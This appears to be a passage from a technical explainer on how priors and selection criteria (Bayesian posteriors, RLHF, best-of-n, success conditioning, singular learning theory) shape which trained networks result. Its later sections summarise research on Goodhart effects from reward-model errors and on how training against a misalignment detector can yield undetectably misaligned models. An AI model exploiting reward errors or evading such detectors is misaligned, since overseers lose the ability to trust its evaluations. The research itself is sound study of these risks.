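The kernel determines the correlation ρ between the outputs for two inputs. If a positive output means the label is yes, the prior probability that both inputs get the same label is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 50% when ρ = 0, 67% when ρ = 0.5 and 86% when ρ = 0.9. Functions that give similar inputs the same label therefore have higher prior probability.

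The main gain is that researchers can estimate the evidence P(S), the probability that a random network fits the whole training set, for datasets on which guess-and-check would never finish. For numerical predictions with a squared-error loss, the posterior has an exact formula. Yes-or-no labels need a further approximation. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked the limit against ten million random draws of a network with two hidden layers of 784 units, labeling ten MNIST images, and the probabilities agreed extremely well. They then used the estimated evidence for training sets of 10,000 images in a bound on the average error ε of a draw from the posterior:

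$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

Here m is the number of training examples and 1 − δ is the confidence. Unlike the guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues, this bound doesn't require the prior probability of the unknown true rule. For a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the bound on the error was 13.4% on two-class MNIST, where the trained network's actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 48.5%, barely below the 50% expected from a coin toss, while the actual error was 32%. The bounds ranked the datasets correctly, and they rose as the experimenters replaced more labels with random ones. Applying the bounds to trained networks assumes that SGD samples roughly from the posterior.

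The limit leaves out feature learning, in which training changes the hidden layers so that they respond to whatever is useful for the task. The kernel is fixed without using the labels, so if two signed pages have nearly unrelated outputs under it, no amount of training data will change that. A network of ordinary width can develop units that respond to signatures and use them on every page, so the Gaussian process could badly understate how often training returns the signature rule. The Gaussian process also describes only functions, so it can't predict which of several internal mechanisms a network uses.

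How much this matters depends on the question. Another referee in the *Peer Review File* suggested that work on the infinite-width limit had already explained why large networks generalize. In their revised paper, Mingard and colleagues answer that the kernel theory shows how a network's bias must line up with its task, but not where the bias comes from or why it so often suits real data. They report that Gaussian-process posteriors closely match the results of SGD on their small networks. They also say that feature learning is probably an important reason for the advantage of neural networks on large datasets.

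### Programs, running time and circuits

A prior over programs doesn't require a particular architecture. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff defined one by feeding random bits to a general-purpose computer, so that a program of l bits has probability 2^(−l). As Dingle and colleagues recount, Leonid Levin later proved that the probability of an output x under this prior lies between 2^(−K(x)) and a constant multiple of it, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The lower bound ensures that simple outputs are always probable, which the upper bound for neural networks doesn't guarantee.

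The choice of computer changes K(x) by at most a constant number of bits, and the same bound holds for every x. The constant hardly matters for very long programs, but when two rules differ in length by only two bits, a constant of 50 bits is large enough to reverse the odds. Saying that the shorter program is more likely therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies the programming language.

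Program length also doesn't reflect running time. A speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, gives slow programs lower probability. In a simple form, the weight 2^(−l) is divided by the number of steps t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit to the program does. A circuit prior depends instead on the number of logic gates. A circuit has no loops, and each gate works once per input, so a computation that repeats a step a million times needs a million copies of the gates for that step.

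These priors differ most on memorization. Suppose one model is a lookup table that stores N yes-or-no answers in a fixed order, using one bit per answer plus 50 bits of code that finds the right entry in 16 steps. Another is a 200-bit program that computes each answer from a rule but takes 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) steps. Each additional unit in the table below halves a model's prior probability.

| What the prior counts | Cost of the slow program | Cost of the lookup table | Program is favored above |
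|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 200 | N + 50 | 150 answers |
| Length and log₂ of running time | 240 | N + 54 | 186 answers |
| Gates | At least 2⁴⁰ | About 3N | About 370 billion answers |

Adding running time in this way barely changes the comparison, because a trillion steps add only 40 bits. Between 150 and 186 answers, the two priors favor different models, and beyond that both favor the rule over the table. The circuit prior favors the table for any dataset of realistic size. However, the last row assumes that the program is translated directly into gates, and the rule can still win if it has a much smaller circuit. Under all three priors, a rule that is both short and fast, such as "yes for every odd page number", soon becomes more probable than the table as the number of answers grows.

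A network with a fixed number of layers, like a circuit, does a limited amount of computation on each input, so its space of models doesn't include a trillion-step program, however short. A language model that writes out intermediate steps can use the same weights repeatedly, so a prior that counts both program length and running time may be the better approximation. Length alone is a poor guide to networks when a short program produces output that looks random. The digits of π, for example, have a short program but look random to a compression algorithm. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect that neural networks will not predict the output of a good pseudorandom generator, even though the generator can be a short program.

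### Recognizing a wrong prior

Poor generalization doesn't show that a prior describes training badly. The ReLU network failed on the faster remainder tasks because its bias didn't suit them, and someone with an accurate prior for that network would have predicted the failure. Similarly, a high value of the evidence P(S) means that the prior suits the data, but the prior may still describe the network's training badly.

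The quickest way to refute a prior is to show that training returns a model the prior excludes. If training returned the "exactly one" rule, for example, the prior of the single unit would be wrong, whatever probabilities it gave to other models. One can also compare predicted and observed frequencies on a version of the system small enough for the outcomes to be counted. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this on seven-input functions, with 118 of the 128 answers in each training set. A Gaussian process with a standard deviation of 10 for the parameters agreed closely with the frequencies under training, and one with a standard deviation of 1 agreed much less well. Anyone who picks the better value after seeing these results still has to test it on other target functions.

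Training on targets of known complexity also tests the prior. If the prior makes every level of complexity about equally probable, but trained networks keep returning functions more complex than a simple target, as they did at σ = 8, then the real bias toward simplicity is weaker than assumed. Another test is to vary something that should have little effect, such as the scale of the initial weights under a ReLU prior. If the trained functions change a lot with the scale, that is evidence against the prior or against the assumption that the optimizer samples from it.

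## Stating the success criterion

Filters, losses and contests between candidates all act on a prior in the same way. They multiply each model's prior probability by a weight w(f), and rescaling then makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$Q(f) = \frac{w(f)\,P(f)}{\sum_g w(g)\,P(g)}$$

Stating the success criterion means working out w. For a pass-or-fail test, w is 1 if a model passes and 0 if it fails, and Q is the posterior from Bayes' rule.

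The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection has moved the distribution away from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_f Q(f)\,\log\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A filter that passes a fraction p of the prior multiplies every surviving probability by 1/p, so the KL divergence is log(1/p). In the scanned-page example, about one draw in 200 passed after twenty labels, so the divergence was about 5.3 nats.

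### From a loss to a weight

A loss grades models instead of passing or failing them. To turn it into a weight, suppose someone wants a distribution Q over models that has a low expected loss but also stays close to the prior. One way to combine the two aims is to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L(f)] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where a larger β makes the loss count for more. The trick is to guess the answer and check it. Define

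$$Q^*(f) = \frac{P(f)\,e^{-\beta L(f)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_g P(g)\,e^{-\beta L(g)}$$

so that log P(f) = log Q\*(f) + βL(f) + log Z. When one substitutes this into the KL term, the expected losses cancel and the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$$

Z doesn't depend on Q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the minimum is at Q = Q\*. The weight is w(f) = exp(−βL(f)). If L is the negative log-probability that a model gives to all the training labels together, then exp(−L) is the likelihood, and β = 1 gives Bayes' rule exactly. As β grows without limit, only the models with the lowest loss keep any probability, in their prior proportions.

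Under a graded criterion, the odds between f and g change by a factor of exp(−β(L(f) − L(g))). Suppose the loss counts mistakes, and the training set contains one signed page without a stamp. The stamp rule makes one mistake on it and the signature rule makes none, so the odds in favor of the signature rule rise from 1:4 to e^β:4. The signature rule then has 40% of the two rules' combined probability if β = 1, and 97% if β = 5. A model that fits slightly worse can therefore keep most of the probability if its prior is large enough. If the clerk had mislabeled that page, the odds would move the other way by the same factor, but a few correctly labeled pages of the same kind would reverse the shift. A strict filter would eliminate both rules, because each would get at least one of these pages wrong.

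The success criterion for a real run should be roughly the loss that the run reached, which corresponds to some finite β. Training doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the belief that trained models satisfy their objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They argue that it fails in practice because the network can't represent every function, the data are a finite sample and the optimizer stops early.

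### Conditioning models and conditioning outputs

The same formula appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, but there it applies to something else. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe it, developers start with a pre-trained base model, fit a reward function to human judgments, and then train the model to get high reward while penalizing its KL divergence from the base model. With π₀(y) for the base model's probability of writing the output y, r(y) for the reward and 1/β for the strength of the penalty, the derivation above gives the optimum

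$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The prior in this formula is one network's distribution over its own outputs, so the base model's tendencies carry over. Suppose the base model writes a polite reply to a customer 10% of the time and a curt one 90% of the time, and polite replies earn one point of reward. With β = 2, a single trained network gives polite replies 45% of the time. If the formula instead gave a posterior over models, 45% could mean that 45% of training runs yield a network that is always polite and the rest yield networks that are always curt.

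Conditioning the outputs also doesn't determine which network training produces, because the formula fixes only the replies to prompts used in training. Different parameter settings can give the same replies, and predicting which one training will find still requires a prior over parameters and a criterion such as "earns about this much reward, minus the penalty".

### Choosing the best of n

Selection can also take the form of a contest. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n outputs, a reward function scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. The weight of an output depends only on its rank. Let u be the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower than a given one. If ties never happen, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An output at rank u wins when the other n − 1 draws all fall below it, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n draws could be the winner,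 so

$$w(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

These weights already average to 1, and the KL divergence is the average of log w under the new distribution:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\left[\log n + (n-1)\log u\right]du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the average of log u under the density nu^(n−1) is −1/n. For n = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. A filter that passed the top one in 64 would cost the full 4.16 nats, and one that cost 3.2 would pass about one in 24. Best-of-64 raises the probability of outputs in the top 6.4% only, and it makes no output more than 64 times as probable. The median output becomes about 10¹⁷ times less probable.

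*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same expression as an upper bound on the divergence. Ties make the true divergence smaller. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, choosing the better one produces a divergence of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers are sampled. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and finds cases where the true divergence levels off as n grows. Estimating the amount of selection from n alone will therefore give too high a value for a model that often repeats the same answers.

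The calculation works for models too. If a company trains 64 networks from independent starting points and keeps the one with the best validation score, the same weights apply to its distribution over trained networks.

### Imitating successes

Instead of keeping only the selected outputs, developers can train on them. They have a model attempt a task many times, discard the failures and train the model to imitate what remains. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this success conditioning and finds it under several names in language-model training and robotics. Let π₀(a | s) be the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, r(s, a) the probability that it eventually succeeds after doing so, and r̄(s) its average success rate from s. By Bayes' rule, the share of action a among the successful attempts is

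$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{r(s,a)}{\bar r(s)}$$

so each action's weight is its success rate.

No part of this procedure looks like optimization, and it had been unclear what problem, if any, it solves. Russo proved that it exactly maximizes a first-order estimate of the improvement in success rate, subject to a limit on how far the new behavior moves from the old. The estimate is first-order because it uses the situations that the old behavior leads to, although the new behavior may lead to others. The limit applies to the χ² divergence,

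$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - 1\right)^2$$

averaged over the situations that occur in successful attempts. Nobody has to choose the size of the limit. It equals the variance of the success rate across actions divided by the square of its mean, which Russo calls action-influence. In every situation, the relative gain from the new choice of action, the χ² divergence and the action-influence are the same number.

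Russo's example has two levers, which succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. A policy that pulls each half the time succeeds at a rate of 0.5. After success conditioning, it pulls the better lever with probability 0.505 and succeeds at a rate of 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to always pulling the better lever. The relative gain, the χ² divergence and the action-influence all equal 0.0001. Exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, but it can leave it almost unchanged when the actions succeed at similar rates. Russo's result doesn't cover finite data, and it gives only one bound on the errors of a network that imitates imperfectly.

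The χ² limit is stricter about rare actions than a KL limit. If the old policy takes an action with probability δ, a fixed KL limit allows the new policy to take it with a probability on the order of 1/log(1/δ), while a fixed χ² limit allows only about √δ. For a one-in-a-million action, ignoring constant factors, these probabilities are 7% under the KL limit and 0.1% under the χ² limit.

Repeating the procedure compounds the weights. In the lever example, k rounds multiply the odds in favor of the better lever by (0.505/0.495)^k, so the policy needs about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. For a single choice like this one, k rounds give each action the weight r^k, which is the exponential weight again, with −log r as the loss and β = k. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that the repeated procedure converges, for a broad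 class of problems with many steps, to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. The limit excludes other actions because an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero. Russo also shows that taking one gradient step before collecting new attempts gives REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, apart from the step size.

When variants in an evolutionary search reproduce in proportion to their fitness, selection follows Bayes' rule with fitness as the likelihood, because each variant's share of the population is multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. Mutation has no counterpart in Bayes' rule. It can introduce a variant whose share was zero, and it can change the odds between equally fit variants. For example, if two such variants are equally common and mutation turns a tenth of the first one's offspring into the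 second, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:11 in one generation. Predicting the outcome therefore requires the mutation rates as well as the prior and the criterion.

### Selecting on a proxy

Success conditioning needs a definition of success, and for tasks with numerical rewards developers often count every attempt above some threshold as a success. Russo tried this with 100 levers that give rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but mostly give rewards near 0 or near 1, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Raising the threshold separated the levers better up to a point, then began to favor the volatile ones. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable lever succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so conditioning favors the reliable lever. At 0.99, the success rates are about 1.5% and 6%, and conditioning makes the average reward worse than choosing levers at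 random.

The threshold is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. How badly this goes depends on the kind of error in the measure. Suppose a candidate's score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. Among candidates with a score of 4, the density of V is proportional to

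$$e^{-v^2/2}\,e^{-(4-v)^2/2} \propto e^{-(v-2)^2}$$

which centers on 2. Half of any score is real, on average. Getting 2 from each source is about 55 times as likely as getting all 4 from one of them, so high scores come from a mixture of merit and luck.

If the error instead follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, its density falls roughly as 1/x⁴, far more slowly than a normal curve.

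| Score | Expected value with normal error | Expected value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, selecting for higher scores helps at first, but the expected value peaks at about 1 and then falls toward zero. A candidate that scores 100 is almost certainly an ordinary one with a very large error.

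Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results for conditioning on a score of at least t, as t grows. Both assume that the value V and the error X are independent and that V has a finite mean. If the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and V's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t, the expected value of the selected candidates approaches the average without selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is so light that errors above t + 1 become negligibly rare compared with errors above t, and V has no upper limit, the expected value grows without bound.

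A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose one output in a billion has a score above 1,000 because of an error in the reward function. A policy that writes such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about a point or more, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.013 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the base model's reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. They don't prove that training finds these policies, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. The χ² divergence of the policy in the example is about 1,000, so a χ² limit would rule it out. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post about the same work, cites a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that bounds the gap between proxy and true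 reward in terms of χ² divergence. But a χ² limit also keeps the new policy close to what the base model already does, so it helps only if the base model is already capable.

The assumption of independence has drawn most of the criticism. One commenter on the post pointed out that smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world that contains more dolls than people. An optimizer that can change the world may leave the range in which the proxy was accurate, and an independent error term doesn't describe that. Even making a proxy more accurate can backfire. Kwa and colleagues consider a V that is standard normal and an error that is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then exactly right about the best candidates. But a score of 10 from a mediocre candidate with a large error is far more common than a true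 value of 10, so hard selection returns mediocre candidates. (The paper gives the limit of the expected value as 0. It should be 1, since candidates near the top of the noisy range need less luck, but the argument survives.)

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that with independent errors, selection can't do worse than a random choice. Another commenter objected to the word "catastrophic" because the worst case is then just wasted effort. The reply was that the average without selection may itself be bad, for instance if it is the behavior of a very capable model with no further training. When errors aren't independent, selection can do harm even if the proxy is right on average for every true value. If the worst candidates have the largest errors, and half of those errors are upward, these candidates supply most of the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value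 alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful, and also finds that the tail of the error determines which form occurs.

Simulations mostly agree with the theory. *Whether or Where?* (2026) applied best-of-n selection to artificial candidates. With normal errors, the true value of the selected candidates kept rising up to n = 512, the largest n tested. With errors from t distributions with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, it rose and then fell at every level of correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom it didn't fall, although that distribution is also heavy-tailed, so the amount of selection matters as well as the tail. When the size of the error varied between candidates, the selected ones could be worse than random picks.

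Real reward functions are harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models and found that the score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. Yet in 2023 Gao and colleagues found that optimizing too hard against such models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and value are not independent in these models. If so, measuring the tails can't show that a criterion is safe to optimize.

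Maier and colleagues conclude that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance and should accept a limit on how far they optimize general-purpose systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits go into specifying the proxy. An agent with limited capabilities, however, can do better than the status quo even with a short specification. Both arguments are about strong optimization, and neither establishes how strong the selection is in a particular training run. That requires an estimate of β, n or the KL divergence.

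### Filtering by a test and training on it

Developers who have a test for some property can train models without it and discard those that fail, or they can include the test in the loss. Suppose half of all models have the property, and the test passes 90% of those that have it and 20% of those that don't. Then 45% of all models have the property and pass, and 10% lack it and pass, so after filtering, 45/55, or 82%, of the remaining models have the property.

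Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that training against a detector can forfeit this gain. In his example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones, and every misaligned AI that fails is very close in its weights to one that passes. Discarding the AIs that fail raises the share of aligned AIs to 50%. If the developers penalize failure during training instead, he expects the share to stay at about 10%, because gradient descent will turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. He compares the two methods to two ways of finding a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Someone who stops people in the street and asks them to translate a phrase will probably find one, but someone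 who puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize will get the first passerby with a translation app.

MacDermott grants that the 10% is an intuition and not a calculation. A response, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, writes the result as odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsound})} \times \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}$$

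Training on the test can change every term on the right. It usually makes the test less informative, but it may also make more models sound, for instance by influencing a model before its values are fixed. In the 50% example, filtering gives odds of 4.5 × 1, so about 82% of the models that pass are sound. If training on the test makes every model pass, passing no longer tells us anything about soundness, and training is better than filtering only if it raises the share of sound models above 82%.

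| | Sound before the test | Sound models that pass | Unsound models that pass | Sound among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering finished models | 50% | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Training only teaches models to pass | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Training also makes more models sound | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A later discussion, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, likewise holds that training against proxies for good behavior can help produce it. Cost also favors training. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes, and in the response's hypothetical each run costs ten billion dollars.

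Filtering works less well when the candidates resemble each other. One person replying to MacDermott expects that either many ideas for alignment will work or almost none will. In the extreme case, all models are sound or all are unsound, with equal probability. If the first model passes, the developers can be 82% confident that it is sound. But if they keep training new models until one passes, they will end up with a passing model in either case, so the policy yields a sound model only half the time. Each failure is evidence that all the models are unsound, and after three failures and then a pass, the probability that the passing model is sound is below 1%. The same person concludes that developers should use failures to learn which training methods are bad, instead of discarding the model and training another.

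The distinction disappears for guess-and-check. Drawing parameters at random until a model both fits the data and passes the test gives the same distribution as drawing models that fit the data and discarding those that fail the test. Either way, 82% of the resulting models are sound. MacDermott's argument therefore depends on gradient descent moving from a failing model to a nearby passing one without starting again. How much difference this makes is an empirical question. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, one participant cites experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which true quality rose and fell at the same relative rate under reinforcement learning as under selection of finished outputs, and assumes by default that the two methods perform equally. But those experiments selected language model outputs by a reward score, and a test for hidden misalignment may be much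 easier to circumvent.

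## Calculating which successful models dominate

The prior and the criterion determine the posterior, but nobody can list every setting of a million parameters and weight each one. Because the parameters vary continuously, any single setting has probability zero anyway. The calculation therefore compares regions of parameter space, each made up of networks that behave in roughly the same way. If L_n(w) is the average loss of the setting w on n training examples, and φ(w) is its prior density, the posterior probability of a region A is proportional to

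$$Z_n(A) = \int_A e^{-n L_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

This is the exponential weight from before, with nL_n as the total loss and β = 1. A region can have a large total weight because its settings fit the data closely or because it contains many settings. Suppose every setting in one region has a total loss 3 nats higher than every setting in another, but the higher-loss region has a hundred times the prior volume. The odds in its favor are 100 × e⁻³, or about 5 to 1.

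Most regions contain both good and bad settings. A setting's weight falls by a factor of e each time its average loss rises by 1/n, so the volume that counts is roughly the volume within 1/n of the region's best loss. That volume shrinks as n grows, faster in some regions than in others. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how fast it shrinks.

### Parameters that make no difference

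Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which different parameter settings always give different predictions and the loss near the best setting is bowl-shaped, rising with the square of the distance in every direction. A model that breaks either condition is singular, and neural networks break both. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. If the weights out of a unit are zero, the weights into it can take any values without affecting the output. Both kinds of change can be made continuously, so the bottom of the loss is a valley, or several valleys that cross, instead of a point. Swapping two units also preserves the output, but it only produces a separate copy of the network.

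The learning coefficient λ describes the volume around such a minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest. For small ε, in the simplest case,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

A lower λ means that more volume remains as the tolerance tightens. (In general, the volume also includes a factor of (−log ε)^(m−1), where the whole number m is called the multiplicity.) *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates λ with the losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴. The table below adds the loss w₁², which does not depend on w₂, and gives the share of settings within the tolerance when both parameters lie between −1 and 1.

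| Loss | λ | Share within 10⁻⁴ | Share within 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 19% | 2% |

In a regular model with d parameters, a tolerance of ε lets each parameter move by about √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. A redundant parameter adds nothing to λ, and a parameter that affects the loss only through its fourth power adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. So 2λ can be thought of as an effective number of parameters. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits of parameter precision needed to halve an error that is already small.

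Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive an exact formula for λ in networks with one hidden layer of units that square their input. With 14 inputs and seven outputs, each hidden unit has 21 weights, and rescaling makes one of them redundant, so a typical unit adds 10 to λ. A network with 30 such units has 630 parameters and a λ of 300, slightly below the regular value of 315. Under some further conditions, the formula gives only 50 for a solution that uses five distinct units. Exact values are rare, and bounds can be loose. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), an earlier upper bound for three-layer networks is sometimes far from the known values.

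The learning coefficient also depends on the source of the data. If changing the weights affects a network's answers only on pages that never occur in the data, the loss stays the same and the change counts as free.

### From volume to free energy

To get the posterior from λ, let L be the lowest average loss in a region, and sort the region's settings by their excess loss ε. The volume between ε and ε + dε is cλε^(λ−1)dε, and each setting there has the weight e^(−nL)e^(−nε). Adding everything up gives

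$$Z_n \approx e^{-nL}\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\,c\lambda\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\varepsilon = c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\;e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The negative logarithm of Z_n is called the free energy, a term from physics:

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n + \text{constant}$$

A region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability. The term nL measures fit, and λ log n is the penalty for needing precise parameters. This derivation treats the training loss as equal to the expected loss on new data. The hard part of Watanabe's theory is handling the random difference between the two losses and minima of every possible shape.

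Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while region B has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 50. If the constants are equal, B gains 0.01n nats relative to A from its better fit and loses 45 log n nats from its smaller volume.

| Examples | B's advantage in fit | A's advantage in volume | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 311 | 10¹³¹ to 1 for A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 414 | 10¹³⁷ to 1 for A |
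| 48,000 | 480 | 485 | 156 to 1 for A |
| 49,000 | 490 | 486 | 56 to 1 for B |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 518 | 10²⁰⁹ to 1 for B |

A dominates up to about 48,600 examples and B dominates beyond that, although A fits worse throughout. With 48,000 examples the posterior almost certainly yields a network from A, but with 2% more data it almost certainly yields one from B. A's lead grows between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, so extrapolating from small datasets would wrongly suggest that A keeps dominating.

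Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, write the condition for A to win as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}{L_A - L_B}$$

which is 45/0.01 = 4,500 here. Doubling the gap in loss halves the right-hand side and brings the switch forward to about 22,550 examples. They apply the formula to a case where A is simple but has unintended behavior, and B is complex and does what the developers want. Even if the intended behavior has the lowest loss of all, a finite dataset may not be enough for the posterior to favor it. The argument establishes that this can happen. How often it does depends on the λ of intended and unintended behaviors in large systems, which their argument doesn't estimate.

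When two regions fit equally well, the odds in favor of the one with the lower λ grow in proportion to n to the power of the difference in λ. This is consistent with the odds rule, which says that data don't change the odds between two models that fit equally well, because the regions contain near misses as well as best fits. More data removes near misses, and a region with a high λ consists mostly of near misses, so it loses more of its volume. Under a strict pass-or-fail criterion, a whole block of settings usually passes, and V(ε) stops shrinking once only this block remains. Then λ is zero, the constant is minus the log of the block's prior probability, and the odds rule holds exactly.

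The same formula predicts generalization. A Bayesian learner's average loss on the next example equals the increase in free energy from adding it, which is about L + λ(log(n + 1) − log n), or L + λ/n. With 1,000 examples, a λ of 5 adds 0.005 nats to the loss per prediction, and a λ of 50 adds 0.05. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that, among solutions that match the true process exactly, the region where the posterior eventually concentrates is therefore also the one that generalizes best.

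### What the formula assumes

In the theory, n is the number of independent examples drawn from one fixed source, not the number of training steps. Going through 10,000 pages a hundred times leaves n at 10,000. If the office scans each form ten times, the ten scans carry little more information than one.

The formula is also asymptotic. It becomes accurate as n grows without limit, but it doesn't specify how large n must be. The terms it omits can matter a lot at ordinary sizes. If B's constant were 100 nats higher than A's, the switch in the example would come about 11,000 examples later. The prior density affects this constant, but it doesn't affect λ as long as it is continuous and above zero at the solution.

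The loss must also be analytic near the solution, meaning that a power series describes it there, and the kink in a ReLU unit can violate this. As *Math for AI safety* stresses, the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and doesn't apply directly to SGD.

### Sampling around a trained network

For a real network, researchers estimate λ in the neighborhood of the parameters that training found, which gives the local learning coefficient. The estimator of Lau and colleagues measures how much the loss rises when one disturbs the parameters at random. It draws settings near the trained network w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)), times a factor that keeps them close to w*. By the volume law, the excess loss of such a draw has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−nβε), and the mean of that distribution is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore recovers λ:

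$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\left(\text{average } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,620. If a network from region B has a loss of 0.09 and random draws around it have an average loss of 0.1008, the estimate of λ is about 50. For a network from region A with a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, the average loss of the draws would be only about 0.1011.

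The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps on small batches, adds random noise, and pulls the parameters back toward w*. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of SGD. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on linear networks, for which theory gives the correct values, and found it accurate at up to 100 million parameters. They also applied it to image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all led to lower estimates and better accuracy on new images, even though training loss reached zero in most runs. These settings aren't part of the prior or the criterion, so conditioning by itself doesn't explain their effect.

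The estimate of the learning coefficient λ depends on the size of the sampled neighborhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the learning coefficient of an area is the smallest value found anywhere in it, so a larger neighborhood can give a lower answer. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses a neighborhood large enough to capture the volume of the minimum but too small to include nearby minima, and scans the sampler's settings for a range in which the estimate stays stable. Such tuning matters most where the loss is flattest. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) got negative estimates for some very degenerate solutions, although the true λ cannot be negative. The estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

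Another problem is that λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. One response is to treat the neighborhood of each point along the training run as its own small Bayesian model, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) does.

### Measuring the volume itself

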